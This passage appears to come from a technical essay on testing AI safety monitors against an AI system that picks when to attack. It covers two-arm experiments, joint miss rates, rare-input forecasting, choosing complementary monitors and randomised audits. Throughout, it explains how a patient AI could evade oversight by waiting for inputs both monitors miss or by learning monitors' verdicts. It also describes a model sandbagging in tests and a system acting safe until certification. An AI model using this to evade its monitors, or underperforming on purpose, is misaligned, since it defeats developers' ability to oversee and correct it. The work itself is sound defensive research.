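Some malware authors used Scan4you, a service run by Ruslans Bondars, to learn whether antivirus software would detect their malware. The U.S. Department of Justice said he ran it for a fee from at least 2009 until 2016. A jury convicted him on charges that included conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a judge sentenced him to 168 months in prison, according to the department's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (2020) affirmed his convictions, which also covered aiding and abetting computer intrusions.

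The case shows that hackers paid for such information, but not how much it raised the engines' miss rates. In the extreme case, a hacker releases only files that no engine currently flags, so the joint miss rate on the day of release is 100%, whether the user runs two engines or fifteen. Extra engines make the hacker discard more files before releasing one, just as extra monitors make a patient AI system pass up more opportunities to attack.

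The comparison probably overstates what an AI system could do, because a malware author can check a file without alerting the victim, whereas an AI system that tries an action on its monitors risks being flagged. Antivirus users also get some protection after a new file is released, because the companies eventually learn to recognise it. Some take longer than others, so, as Bishop and colleagues point out, someone who runs several engines is exposed only until the fastest company recognises the file.

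## What experiments with a choosing attacker measure

In a test on fixed inputs, the tester decides which inputs contain attacks. To measure the effect of an attacker's choices, a developer can run a control experiment in which the red team decides when to attack. A high joint miss rate in this experiment could mean that the red team timed its attacks well or just that it wrote good attacks, so the developer also needs a comparison that separates the two.

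### Two arms that differ only in the choice

Suppose a developer has 200 coding tasks, and the red team prepares one attack for each. The experiment has two arms, which use the same tasks, attacks and monitors. In the random arm, the red team attacks a random subset of the tasks. In the choosing arm, the attacker looks at each task and either launches the attack or does the task honestly.

The red team should prepare the attacks in advance, because an attacker that wrote them after choosing which tasks to attack might put more effort into the promising ones. The difference between the arms would then mix the effect of choosing inputs with the effect of better attacks. With prepared attacks, each task has the same attack in both arms, and only the attack profile differs.

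The attacker must be free to abstain and have a reason to, because an attacker that loses nothing when a monitor flags it does best by attacking on every task. The experimenter can therefore allow exactly 20 attacks, or end the run at the first flag. These rules encourage different choices, so a joint miss rate applies only to the rule it was measured under. An attacker that sees all 200 tasks at once can compare them before choosing, which makes its job easier. Presenting the tasks one at a time is more realistic, because a deployed system has to decide on each task as it arrives.

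Political scientists have used a similar design. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, point out that random assignment gives only the average effect of a treatment, even though people outside the experiment often choose whether to take it. They keep the random assignment but let some participants choose. This gives the average effect and separate effects for people who are inclined to take the treatment and people who aren't. With monitors, the corresponding groups are the tasks that the attacker would choose for an attack and those it wouldn't.

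Two 2026 studies, *Attack Selection in Agentic AI Control Evaluations Meaningfully Decreases Safety* and *Attack Selection Reduces Safety in Concentrated AI Control Settings against Trusted Monitoring*, found that letting attackers choose when to attack lowered measured safety. The first, however, describes its reductions as upper bounds on the effect.

### Recording every verdict

When one flag is enough to stop an action, a developer may save money by not running monitor B on attacks that monitor A has already flagged. The log then shows how many attacks got past both monitors, but it lacks B's verdict on every attack that A caught. The developer knows J but can't calculate R_B or Q_B, and so can't calculate the product estimate or the two factors. Experimenters should therefore run both monitors on every attack and record both verdicts, with neither monitor seeing the other's.

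The monitors should also read the attacks on tasks that the attacker passed over. These attacks already exist, and nobody has to carry them out for the monitors to read them. The extra verdicts give each monitor's miss rate over the whole pool, with much less noise than the random arm's estimate of the same rate. For example, if both monitors miss the same 6 attacks out of 200, a random arm with 20 attacks has about a 53% chance of including none of the six.

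With complete records, a developer may not need a separate random arm, because the average over the pool is the expected result of choosing from it at random. A random arm is still useful if a monitor's verdict depends on what happened earlier in the session, since reading an attack out of order could then change the verdict.

A developer needs harmless tasks to count false alarms, but they cannot replace these attacks. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) studied monitors that approve payments. Shared errors on unattacked items barely predicted which monitors failed together under attack, with rank correlations of 0.14 in a pilot and −0.11 in a second experiment.

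Here is what the records might look like for two imaginary monitors and an attacker that may make 20 attacks:

| Attacks | Number | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 200 | 25 (12.5%) | 25 (12.5%) | 6 (3.0%) |
| Attacker's choice | 20 | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) |
| Passed over | 180 | 17 (9.4%) | 17 (9.4%) | 2 (1.1%) |

The product estimate is 12.5% × 12.5%, or 1.56%. The joint miss rate under attack is 20%, which is 12.8 times as high. The miss-rate factor is 0.40 × 0.40 / 0.0156, or about 10.2, and the dependence factor is 0.20 / 0.16, or 1.25. Most of the gap therefore comes from each monitor individually missing a larger share of attacks on the tasks the attacker picked.

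In the same records, the joint miss rate over all 200 attacks is 3%, which is 1.9 times the product estimate. A developer would have found this part of the gap by testing the monitors together on that fixed pool. The test would not have measured the further 6.7-fold increase caused by the attacker's choices.

However, four joint misses in 20 attacks are too few to estimate the attacker's joint miss rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 44%, so even if the product estimate were exact, the true multiple could be anywhere from about 4 to 28.

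### The weakest inputs in the pool

A red team may choose badly, and a better attacker might have evaded both monitors more often on the same 200 tasks. To limit how much more often, the tester uses the complete records after the experiment to rank the tasks by θ_A(x)·θ_B(x), the probability that both monitors miss the attack, and averages the 20 highest values. No attacker that makes 20 of these attacks can have a higher expected joint miss rate than this average, however much it knows about the monitors. For an attacker that makes only one attack, the limit is the highest value in the pool.

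The tester can easily overestimate this upper bound by having each monitor read each attack only once. Suppose every task is equally hard, and each monitor independently has a 12.5% chance of missing the attack on any of them. The joint miss rate is then 1.56% on every task, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing. But about three of the 200 attacks will get past both monitors by luck. If the tester then treats those three as the jointly weakest inputs, the upper bound for three attacks comes out as 100% instead of 1.56%.

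To avoid this, the tester can run the monitors on each attack many times, using half of the runs to pick the 20 weakest tasks and the other half to score them. This gives a fair estimate for those 20 tasks, but it tends to be slightly below the true maximum because the tester will have ranked some tasks wrongly. Scoring the tasks with the same runs used to pick them tends to give too high a score. The true maximum probably lies between the two scores, and more runs bring them closer together. Fixed rules need only one run because they always give the same result for the same attack.

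Suppose the fresh readings give a joint miss rate of 28% for the 20 weakest tasks in the example, which is the limit for an attacker choosing from this pool. Random attacks get past both monitors 3% of the time and the red team managed 20%, so the red team achieved about two thirds of the possible increase. If a red team comes close to the limit, a better-informed attacker could not do much better on the same pool. If it falls far short, the monitors' apparent safety depends on the attacker not knowing which tasks they are weakest on.

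### Inputs that are missing from the pool

The limit applies only to the pool. If one input in 1,000 is jointly weak, the probability that a pool of 200 independently drawn tasks contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

In the other 82% of cases, the pool contains no jointly weak input for the attacker, or a tester searching afterwards, to find. Yet the coding assistant would come across about one a day. A pool of about 3,000 tasks would raise the 18% to 95%. So an experiment with a skilled attacker, complete records and careful statistics can still miss weaknesses that a long deployment would expose.

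Some of the missing inputs may be of kinds the tester has never thought of. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate how often new kinds will turn up. The tester divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 random attacks produce joint misses of seven kinds, and four of those kinds occur only once, the chance that the next random attack will produce a joint miss of a new kind is about 4 in 1,000.

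A tester who keeps recalculating this figure and stops when it looks low enough tends to stop after a lucky run. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) account for this with an upper limit that holds throughout testing with a chosen confidence, however often the tester checks it. The basic version requires the tester to draw tasks independently from the distribution expected in deployment, and they extend it to tasks from a different distribution.

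This limit is useful against accidents, but it weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs in ordinary use. An attacker that recognises the inputs that cause a rare failure can wait for such an input before attacking.

### Twenty attacks without a joint miss

Now suppose the attacker makes 20 chosen attacks and the monitors catch them all. The observed joint miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above zero. If it is q, the probability of seeing no joint miss in n independent attacks is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q that makes this probability 5%:

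(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139

A true joint miss rate of about 14% is therefore still consistent with the result. At the 99% confidence used earlier for failure-free tests, the upper limit would be 21%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports the same 13.9% limit for an AI evaluation method that raised no false alarms on 20 components, and warns that this limit gives no guarantee for classes of component outside the test.

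When an event has not occurred in a sample of more than 30 cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this shortcut, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. By this rule, showing that the joint miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 chosen attacks without a joint miss.

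Experiments with a choosing attacker need many tasks, because the attacker passes up most of them. Collecting 300 attacks takes 3,000 tasks if the attacker attacks on one task in ten, and 300,000 if it waits for an input that comes up once in 1,000 tasks. Rerunning a small pool of tasks doesn't help much, because the attacks fall on the same few inputs each time. It is therefore harder to show that monitors are safe against a more selective attacker.

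On the other hand, one chosen attack can be worth many random ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures a clean result by how far it shifts the odds between a riskier and a safer hypothesis about the system. Let q₁ be the chance of a harmful outcome in one trial under the riskier hypothesis, and q₀ the chance under the safer one. After n trials without harm, the odds in favour of the riskier hypothesis change by a factor of

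[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds by 0.77, which barely changes them. Kaur shows that the formula also applies to adaptive red teaming, where q₁ and q₀ can be much further apart.

Suppose a developer is unsure whether the weak inputs of the earlier pair of monitors, each weak on a tenth of inputs, overlap on 1% of opportunities or not at all. Random attacks get past both monitors 1.56% of the time if there is an overlap and 1.0% if there isn't, so each failed random attack multiplies the odds of an overlap by 0.994. An attacker that looks for the jointly weakest inputs succeeds 64% of the time if there is an overlap and 4% if there isn't, so each of its failures multiplies the odds by 0.375. One failure by this attacker is as much evidence against an overlap as about 170 failed random attacks.

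This advantage depends on the attacker being able to recognise jointly weak inputs. If it can't, its choices are no better than random and its failures provide little evidence. Kaur makes a related point that a high success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative, because an attacker that succeeds 90% of the time under both hypotheses provides no evidence for either. A tester could check whether the red team can choose well by first giving it a pair of monitors with a deliberately planted overlap in their weaknesses and measuring how often its attacks fall there. Twenty failed attacks are much more informative if the red team has passed such a check.

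### Testing each kind of task

A developer who doesn't trust the red team's choices can also prepare for other attack profiles by testing each kind of task enough. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) works out how much testing this takes for nuclear protection systems, which have to respond to several classes of emergency. In its example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes in proportion to how often each is expected, which gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on its failure probability.

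One class is so rare that it received only six tests. Six tests without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of up to 39% in that class. If the class turns out to make up 10.2% of real emergencies instead of 0.2%, the limit rises to 4.0%, about 40 times as high, because 10.2% of 39% is 4.0%. Bishop and Povyakalo were concerned with uncertain forecasts rather than attackers, but an attacker that sent everything to the rare class would raise the limit to 39%.

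A small number of extra tests in the right place can remedy moderate errors in the forecast. Adding 300 tests for the rare class, a tenth of the original total, lowers the limit from 4.0% to 0.22%. Protecting against an attacker that may concentrate on any one class takes many more tests. By their formula, each class then needs about as many tests as the whole system did before, so five classes need roughly 15,000 tests instead of 3,000.

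For monitors, a test would be an attack on a task of a given kind, and a failure would be a joint miss. Even 15,000 attacks without a joint miss would only cover attackers that choose between kinds of task. An attacker that can also tell easy tasks from hard ones within a kind would have an attack profile that the tester has not sampled.

### Extrapolating to rarer inputs

Another approach is to infer how bad the rarest inputs are from the worst ones in the pool. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this, which predicts harmful responses in large deployments from small tests. The method estimates the probability that each query leads the model to respond in the unwanted way. These probabilities contain information that a count of failures would miss, because a query that produced no harmful response in one attempt might still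 have a 1% chance of producing one.

The method assumes that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let p(n) be the probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert p(n) into a score, −ln(−ln p(n)), which under fairly general conditions rises linearly with the logarithm of n once n is large. This result comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to larger n.

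The same calculation could be applied to monitors by using θ_A(x)·θ_B(x) as the probability. Suppose that one input in 100 has a joint miss probability of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 5%. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p(n) by the same number, here 3.00/4.61, or 0.65. The forecast is then:

| Rarity of the input | Joint miss probability of at least | Basis |
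|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 44% | forecast |

A developer who tested these monitors on 1,000 inputs would see none on which both were likely to fail, but would have reason to expect some in a deployment with a million opportunities to attack.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models, mostly with requests for information about dangerous substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all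 the queries rather than only the most extreme ones. Such forecasts seem accurate enough to warn a developer that a pool is too small, but not to certify a low joint miss rate.

The forecast's main assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt their queries, but did not study this. The assumption matters less when the attacker can only choose among the tasks users send. Its attacks have a different distribution from the tasks, but the forecast covers the weakest input among all the tasks, whether or not the attacker uses it. The tester therefore needs a pool of tasks that resembles the stream of opportunities, and doesn't have to predict the attacker's choices. This approach no longer works if the attacker can influence which tasks it receives.

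The forecast also assumes that the rarest inputs are more extreme versions of inputs in the pool. If one input in 10,000 gives no sign that the action is harmful, both monitors may miss the attack every time, although nothing in a pool of 1,000 suggested they would. A fixed rule causes a similar problem because it always catches or always misses a given input, so there are no intermediate miss probabilities to show which inputs it nearly missed. To make a forecast for a rule paired with a model, the tester would have to extrapolate from the model's miss probabilities on only the inputs that the rule misses, which leaves much less data.

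A tester can include more of the cases that are likely to fail and then correct for the oversampling, instead of extrapolating. This is called importance sampling, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) lists it and extrapolation as the two usual ways to estimate the risk of rare events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results to match the original.

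A tester who suspects that monitors are jointly weak on a certain kind of task could draw it ten times as often as it occurs and count each result as a tenth. This estimates the joint miss rate for random attacks with less noise. The tester can also reweight the same verdicts to estimate the joint miss rate for any stated rule of attack, as long as the sample includes the inputs that the rule would use. But importance sampling can only concentrate on weaknesses that the tester already suspects. Jones and colleagues say that searching for the worst inputs by optimisation has a similar drawback, because the search may cover the wrong inputs. It may also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

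### Attackers that differ from the one in the test

The two arms isolate the effect of the attack profile for one attacker, one pool and one set of monitors. A deployed AI system may know more about the monitors than the red team did, perhaps because it has seen many of their verdicts. The limit from the weakest inputs accounts for this, but only within the pool. A deployed system may also have a much longer stream of opportunities, which lets it wait for better ones than any in the pool.

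Developers often test how well a particular model could choose when to attack by having that model play the attacker. If it is misaligned, it may choose badly on purpose to make the monitors look better than they are. Running more trials then helps little, because a hundred poor choices may reflect one decision to hold back. Kaur argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the trials together can't provide more information than that strategy reveals. The tester can also have people or a different model make the choices, and the limit from the weakest inputs doesn't depend on the attacker's choices. But that limit will also be too low if whoever writes the 200 attacks doesn't try to make them succeed.

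A system can also hold back when it isn't playing the attacker. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can exclude an adversary that behaves exactly like an unattacked system until certification and becomes active afterwards. A choosing-attacker experiment tests only how the monitors would perform if the system did attack, and provides no evidence about whether it will.

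The results also go out of date when the developer changes a monitor. If the records are complete, the tester can run the new monitor on the same 200 attacks and recalculate the product estimate and the limit from the weakest inputs within hours. But the tester has to rerun the choosing arm, because 20 attacks picked with the old pair in mind will probably make the new pair look safer than it is.

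### When the test attacker knows too much

The experiment can also make monitors look worse than they are, because a red team may know things that a real attacker wouldn't. People have long argued about this problem in tests of US airport security. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got 95% of their test items past airport screeners. John Pistole, who had headed the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) until 2014, called the result very disconcerting in a radio interview, KVNF's *ABC News Report Is 'Very Disconcerting,' Former TSA Administrator Says* (2015). But he pointed out that the testers, unlike terrorists, know the standard procedures and the technical capabilities of the machines.

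Pistole also objected that such tests cover only a narrow part of the security system. For example, intelligence agencies can't detect a plot during a test because no real plot exists. TSA's *Covert Testing* likewise says that the testers have insider knowledge and don't have to get past the agency's 18 other layers of security. A test of AI monitors may also leave out other safeguards, such as limits on what the system can access or people who review its work later. When it does, the joint miss rate is correct for the monitors but overstates the chance that an attack causes harm.

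In *Reassessing Airport Security*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the TSA had excused earlier test failures by calling the tests unrealistic, which was almost certainly untrue. He argued that it could not use this excuse in 2015, because the testers had shown no exceptional skill at hiding weapons and the failures were spread over many airports. An organisation that fails a test has a motive to call the attacker unrealistic. An AI developer's objection of this kind deserves more weight if the developer says before the test what a realistic attacker would know.

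The US Government Accountability Office's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that one of the two TSA offices running covert tests had chosen its scenarios largely by professional judgement, without using the agency's own assessment of which threats were most likely. It also compared results when airport staff and headquarters staff ran the same tests, using about 12,000 tests from 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. A developer could similarly let two red teams choose from the same pool. If their joint miss rates differ by more than chance would explain, the result depends heavily on who plays the attacker.

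The developer can also vary what the red team knows. One team might know only that monitors exist, a second might have a general description of them, and a third might see their past verdicts on other tasks. If all three get similar results, it matters little which of them resembles a real attacker. If only the third does much better, the developer has learned that the monitors' safety depends on keeping past verdicts secret.

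## Choosing monitors against an attacker who chooses inputs

Running every available monitor on every action is usually too expensive, so a developer has to choose a set. The set that lets through the fewest random attacks may protect far less well than another set against an attacker that chooses when to attack.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

Suppose each opportunity allows one of two types of attack. Type 1 makes up 90% of random attacks and type 2 makes up 10%. The developer already runs monitor A and can add either B or C, which cost the same and raise the same number of false alarms. Within each type, the monitors miss attacks independently.

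| Monitors | Type 1 missed | Type 2 missed | Random attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| C | 50% | 10% | 46% |
| A with B | 1% | 30% | 3.9% |
| A with C | 5% | 6% | 5.1% |

By itself, C is much weaker than B. A and B together also have a lower average joint miss rate than A and C (3.9% versus 5.1%). But an attacker that waits for type 2 opportunities gets past A and B 30% of the time, while it can get past A and C at most 6% of the time.

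To write the two criteria as formulas, let wᵢ be the share of random attacks that belong to type i, and let Q_A,i and Q_B,i be the two monitors' miss rates on that type. Then

average joint miss rate = Σ wᵢ·Q_A,i·Q_B,i

worst-case joint miss rate = the largest value of Q_A,i·Q_B,i over all types i

Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing a pair of intrusion detectors that makes the average small. The worst case doesn't depend on the weights wᵢ, so a developer can calculate it without knowing how common each type of attack is. This helps because an attacker may change the weights after learning what the developer expects. Brown and Cox imagine a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood and an attacker who sees the ranking and picks the middle one, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

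The choice between B and C is sensitive to the weights. Pairing A with C gives a lower average than pairing A with B when type 2 makes up more than a seventh (about 14.3%) of attacks. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the attacker will use only type 2, and otherwise expects random attacks, the next attack has a 14.5% chance of being type 2, which is enough to favour C.

The choice of pair also depends on how much harm each type of attack can do. If a type 2 attack does less than a sixth of the harm of a type 1 attack, A with B is the better pair even against an attacker that always picks the most damaging option. Missing 30% of type 2 attacks then leads to less expected harm than missing 5% of type 1 attacks, as A with C does.

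Independence within each type is a strong assumption, but dropping it strengthens the case for C. Since a joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two monitors' own miss rates, A and C both miss at most 10% of either type, however much their misses overlap, while A and B could both miss up to 50% of type 2. With the greatest possible overlap, A with C is better even against random attacks, at 10% against 14%. (These limits hold only if the attacker can't recognise the weakest inputs within a type.)

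Real monitors can perform much better on some types of harmful content than on others. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrail models, which flag harmful content, and scored them using F1. This measure combines the share of harmful cases a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. On material based on Instagram's rules, the models averaged 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. A developer who looked only at an overall score would not see this gap.

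Ranking monitors individually can produce a poor set even without an attacker. If a developer could choose any two of the three monitors above, B and C would have the best worst case, at 5%, and an average of 5.0%. This pair leaves out A, although A is much better than C by itself. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared panels of five and seven language-model judges with panels of the individually most accurate judges, and always found another panel that was both more accurate and more diverse. Replacing at most two of those top judges raised a measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

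### Three aims for diversity

Developers who want "diverse" monitors may have different aims. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three, which they call separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity.

Separation means isolating components from shared causes of failure. For example, engineers give two machines separate power supplies, or keep two programming teams from talking to each other. At best, separation would make their failures independent, and Littlewood and Strigini don't expect it to achieve that, because the components still receive the same inputs. With monitors, separation might mean using models from different companies and hiding each monitor's verdicts from the other.

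Forced diversity means making the components react differently to the influences they can't avoid sharing, for example by requiring two programs to use different algorithms. This can in principle make the covariance negative, but Littlewood and Strigini say there is no clear guide to how large the benefit will be. Pairing a list of rules with a language model is a form of forced diversity, and in Yang's tests the two missed attacks almost independently.

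Tailored diversity requires more knowledge, because the designer must know where each component is weak to choose another that is strong there. For example, a designer might pair two pieces of hardware that are most reliable at different temperatures. In a layered defence, each layer should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. Monitor C complements monitor A in this way, although it is a poor monitor by itself.

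Only tailoring deals directly with attack selection. A and B already miss attacks independently within each type, so separating them further would achieve nothing, yet they both miss 30% of type 2 attacks. Separation and forced diversity can make it rarer for the monitors to be weak on the same input, so the attacker has to wait longer, but the developer doesn't learn from either method which inputs those are.

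Littlewood and Strigini reviewed proposals for using diversity in computer security in 2004 and found that most relied on separation or forced diversity, without tailoring to particular threats. They also criticised a simple form of tailoring: listing the attacks each detector covers and choosing the pair with the longest combined list. This ignores how reliably a detector catches the attacks on its list. If "covers" means catching at least half of a type, B and C each cover both types. Pairing A with either would then look equally good, although the worst case is 30% with B and 6% with C.

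A developer who can tell from a task which type of attack it allows can do better than either pair. Running A on everything, B on type 1 opportunities and C on type 2 opportunities gives a joint miss rate of 1% on type 1 and 6% on type 2. The average is 1.5%, lower than for A with B, and the worst case is the same as for A with C. Each action still passes through only two monitors, but the developer has to maintain three. An attacker that can make a type 2 opportunity look like type 1 will also face A and B instead of A and C.

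### Concentrating or spreading protection

The same conflict arises when a developer decides which weaknesses to fix. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) compared how best to divide a limited budget among sites when the danger comes from chance and when it comes from an adversary. They assumed that each additional unit of spending at a given site does the same amount of good. The best policy against chance is to concentrate the money on the sites where it does the most good, whereas the best policy against an adversary is to spread it so as to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget proportionally.

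Suppose three types of attack make up 80%, 15% and 5% of random attacks, and a set of monitors jointly misses 20%, 25% and 30% of them, respectively. The developer has time to cut these miss rates by a total of 15 percentage points.

| How the developer spends the time | Joint miss rates by type | Random attacks | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvements | 20%, 25%, 30% | 21.3% | 30% |
| All on the most common type | 5%, 25%, 30% | 9.3% | 30% |
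| On the weakest types first | 20%, 20%, 20% | 20% | 20% |
| In proportion to how common each type is | 8%, 22.8%, 29.3% | 11.3% | 29.3% |

Working on the weakest types first leaves all three equally weak, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. But if attacks turn out to be random, this policy lets through 20% of them instead of 9.3%. A developer who expects mostly accidents or careless misuse would have good reason to concentrate on the common type.

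Research on layered defences finds a similar contrast. *Modeling defensive resource allocation in multilayered systems under probabilistic and strategic risks* (2025) concludes that a defender facing chance risks should invest more in the outer layers, while one facing an adversary should divide resources so that the attacker has no reason to prefer any layer. In *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection*, Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues (2022) model a stadium with inner and outer rings of inspection. Their basic model maximises the contraband that inspectors catch, assuming that a known, fixed amount arrives along each path. They needed a separate version for adversaries who see where security has changed and switch paths.

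How widely a defender should spread protection depends on what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox show this with the attacker described earlier, who has one plan with a 30% chance of success and another with a 60% chance. If the defender does nothing, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts that plan's death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts either plan's toll to 200,000. The attacker cares only whether the attack succeeds, not how many people it kills.

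If the attacker can't learn anything more, it will use the 60% plan. It is then better to concentrate the defence on that plan than to split it. Concentrating saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average, while splitting saves 0.6 × 800,000, or 480,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out whether the 60% plan would work before choosing, and falls back on the 30% plan if it wouldn't. Protecting heavily against the 60% plan still saves 540,000 lives on average, but splitting the defence now saves

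0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

Splitting has become the better choice, although neither plan's initial chance of success has changed. The advantage is much larger if the attacker can research both plans. In that case, Brown and Cox assume that it uses the 30% plan whenever that plan would work, and the 60% plan when only that one would. Working out the expected lives saved in each case gives:

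| What the attacker can find out | Protect heavily against the 60% plan | Protect lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether the 60% plan would work | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 378,000 | 576,000 |

Research matters only if it could change the attacker's decision. Suppose it could only move the 60% estimate to 40% or 80%, and the 30% estimate to 25% or 35%. Even 40% is more than 35%, so the attacker would still choose the same plan and the defender should still concentrate.

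Brown and Cox advise a defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out to prepare for the worst possibility. In the three cases in the table, protecting heavily against the 60% plan leaves up to 342,000 expected deaths, while splitting the defence leaves at most 144,000, so the defender should split it. A developer of monitors can more easily justify concentrating on the common types of task if even the best-informed red team can't tell which type the monitors are weak on.

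### Inspecting at random

Sometimes a developer can afford to run only one monitor on each action. Suppose monitor D catches every type 1 attack and misses every type 2 attack, while monitor E does the reverse. Every task allows both types of attack, so the developer can't use the task to decide which monitor to run. The attacker's chance of success is:

| Monitor that runs | Type 1 attack | Type 2 attack |
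|---|---|---|
| D | 0% | 100% |
| E | 100% | 0% |
| D or E, by coin toss | 50% | 50% |

If the attacker knows which monitor is running, it uses the type of attack that the monitor misses and always succeeds. If the developer tosses a coin to choose the monitor for each action, the attacker succeeds only half the time. This holds even if the attacker knows about the coin toss, as long as it doesn't learn the outcome before it acts. If the first flag stops the attacker for good, the coin toss limits it to one success on average.

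A fair coin is best here because each monitor catches the type of attack the other misses. If D runs with probability p, a type 1 attack succeeds with probability 1 − p and a type 2 attack with probability p. The attacker picks the type more likely to succeed, so the attacker's chance of success is lowest when p is one half.

When two monitors' miss rates are less symmetric, the best odds of running each are uneven. Suppose the developer must choose between A and C from the first example, and every task again allows both types of attack. The attacker succeeds 60% of the time if A always runs and 50% of the time if C always runs. If A runs with probability p and C runs otherwise, the attacker's chances are 0.5 − 0.4p with type 1 and 0.1 + 0.5p with type 2. These are equal when p is 4/9, and the attacker then succeeds 32% of the time whichever type it uses.

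Randomising also misses more random attacks than A alone, which would miss only 15% of them. Its 32% miss rate is far above the 6% that the developer would get by running both monitors on every action. Randomising is therefore a good use of a small budget, but if the budget can be increased, running both monitors is much better.

The theory behind this comes from Stackelberg security games. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the usual setup, in which the defender commits to a plan for patrols or inspections and the attacker observes the plan before choosing a target. A pure strategy is one fixed assignment of guards to targets, and a mixed strategy gives each possible assignment a probability. The defender looks for the mixed strategy that minimizes the harm from the attacker's best response.

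Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using such a system, called ARMOR, in 2007, because they couldn't patrol every terminal at once. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that they kept it for ten years after internal evaluations, but that its benefit was hard to measure because attacks were so rare. Developers who randomise their monitors will probably have the same difficulty, and may have to rely on red-team experiments.

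Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using security games to oversee AI systems. They argue that audits should be random because an attacker can exploit a fixed pattern after learning only a little about it. They don't expect real attackers to see the whole auditing policy, but they think it prudent to plan for attackers who see part of it, because a policy that works against them will probably work against less informed ones. They also list unsolved problems, including how to choose the payoff that a security game needs for each target. Nobody knows how to estimate these payoffs well for AI systems, and it is unclear how to set them so that reviewers' time goes to rare disasters and not just to average errors.

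### When the attacker learns the outcome

A random choice protects the developer only while its outcome is secret. If the attacker learns the result of the coin toss 20% of the time, it succeeds every time it knows the result and half the time otherwise, for a total of 60%. A developer who tosses the coin once a day instead of once per action gives the attacker more time to learn the result.

Leaks can do more damage when the defender's choices are linked. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows this with four sites and two guards. The defender gains 1 point if the attacker strikes site 1 or 2 while it is guarded and loses 2 if it is unguarded. For sites 3 and 4, the gain is 2 points and the loss is 1. Without leaks, the defender does best by guarding sites 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each and sites 3 and 4 one third of the time each. The defender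 then breaks even on average, wherever the attacker strikes.

The defender can achieve these proportions by sending the guards to sites 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 and to sites 3 and 4 with probability 1/3. But an attacker who can see whether site 1 is guarded then knows where both guards are, and the defender loses 4/3 of a point on average. Xu and colleagues find that the best plan against this attacker is to always guard site 1. The other guard goes to site 2 with probability 5/9 and to sites 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each, which reduces the average loss to 1/3 of a point.

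The attacker learns nothing from looking at site 1 under this plan, because a guard is always there. The equivalent for monitors might be to always run those whose activity the AI system can observe, and to randomise only the others. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is computationally hard in general, even when only one site leaks, but a developer choosing among a handful of monitors could compare all the options.

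### More monitors, more alarms

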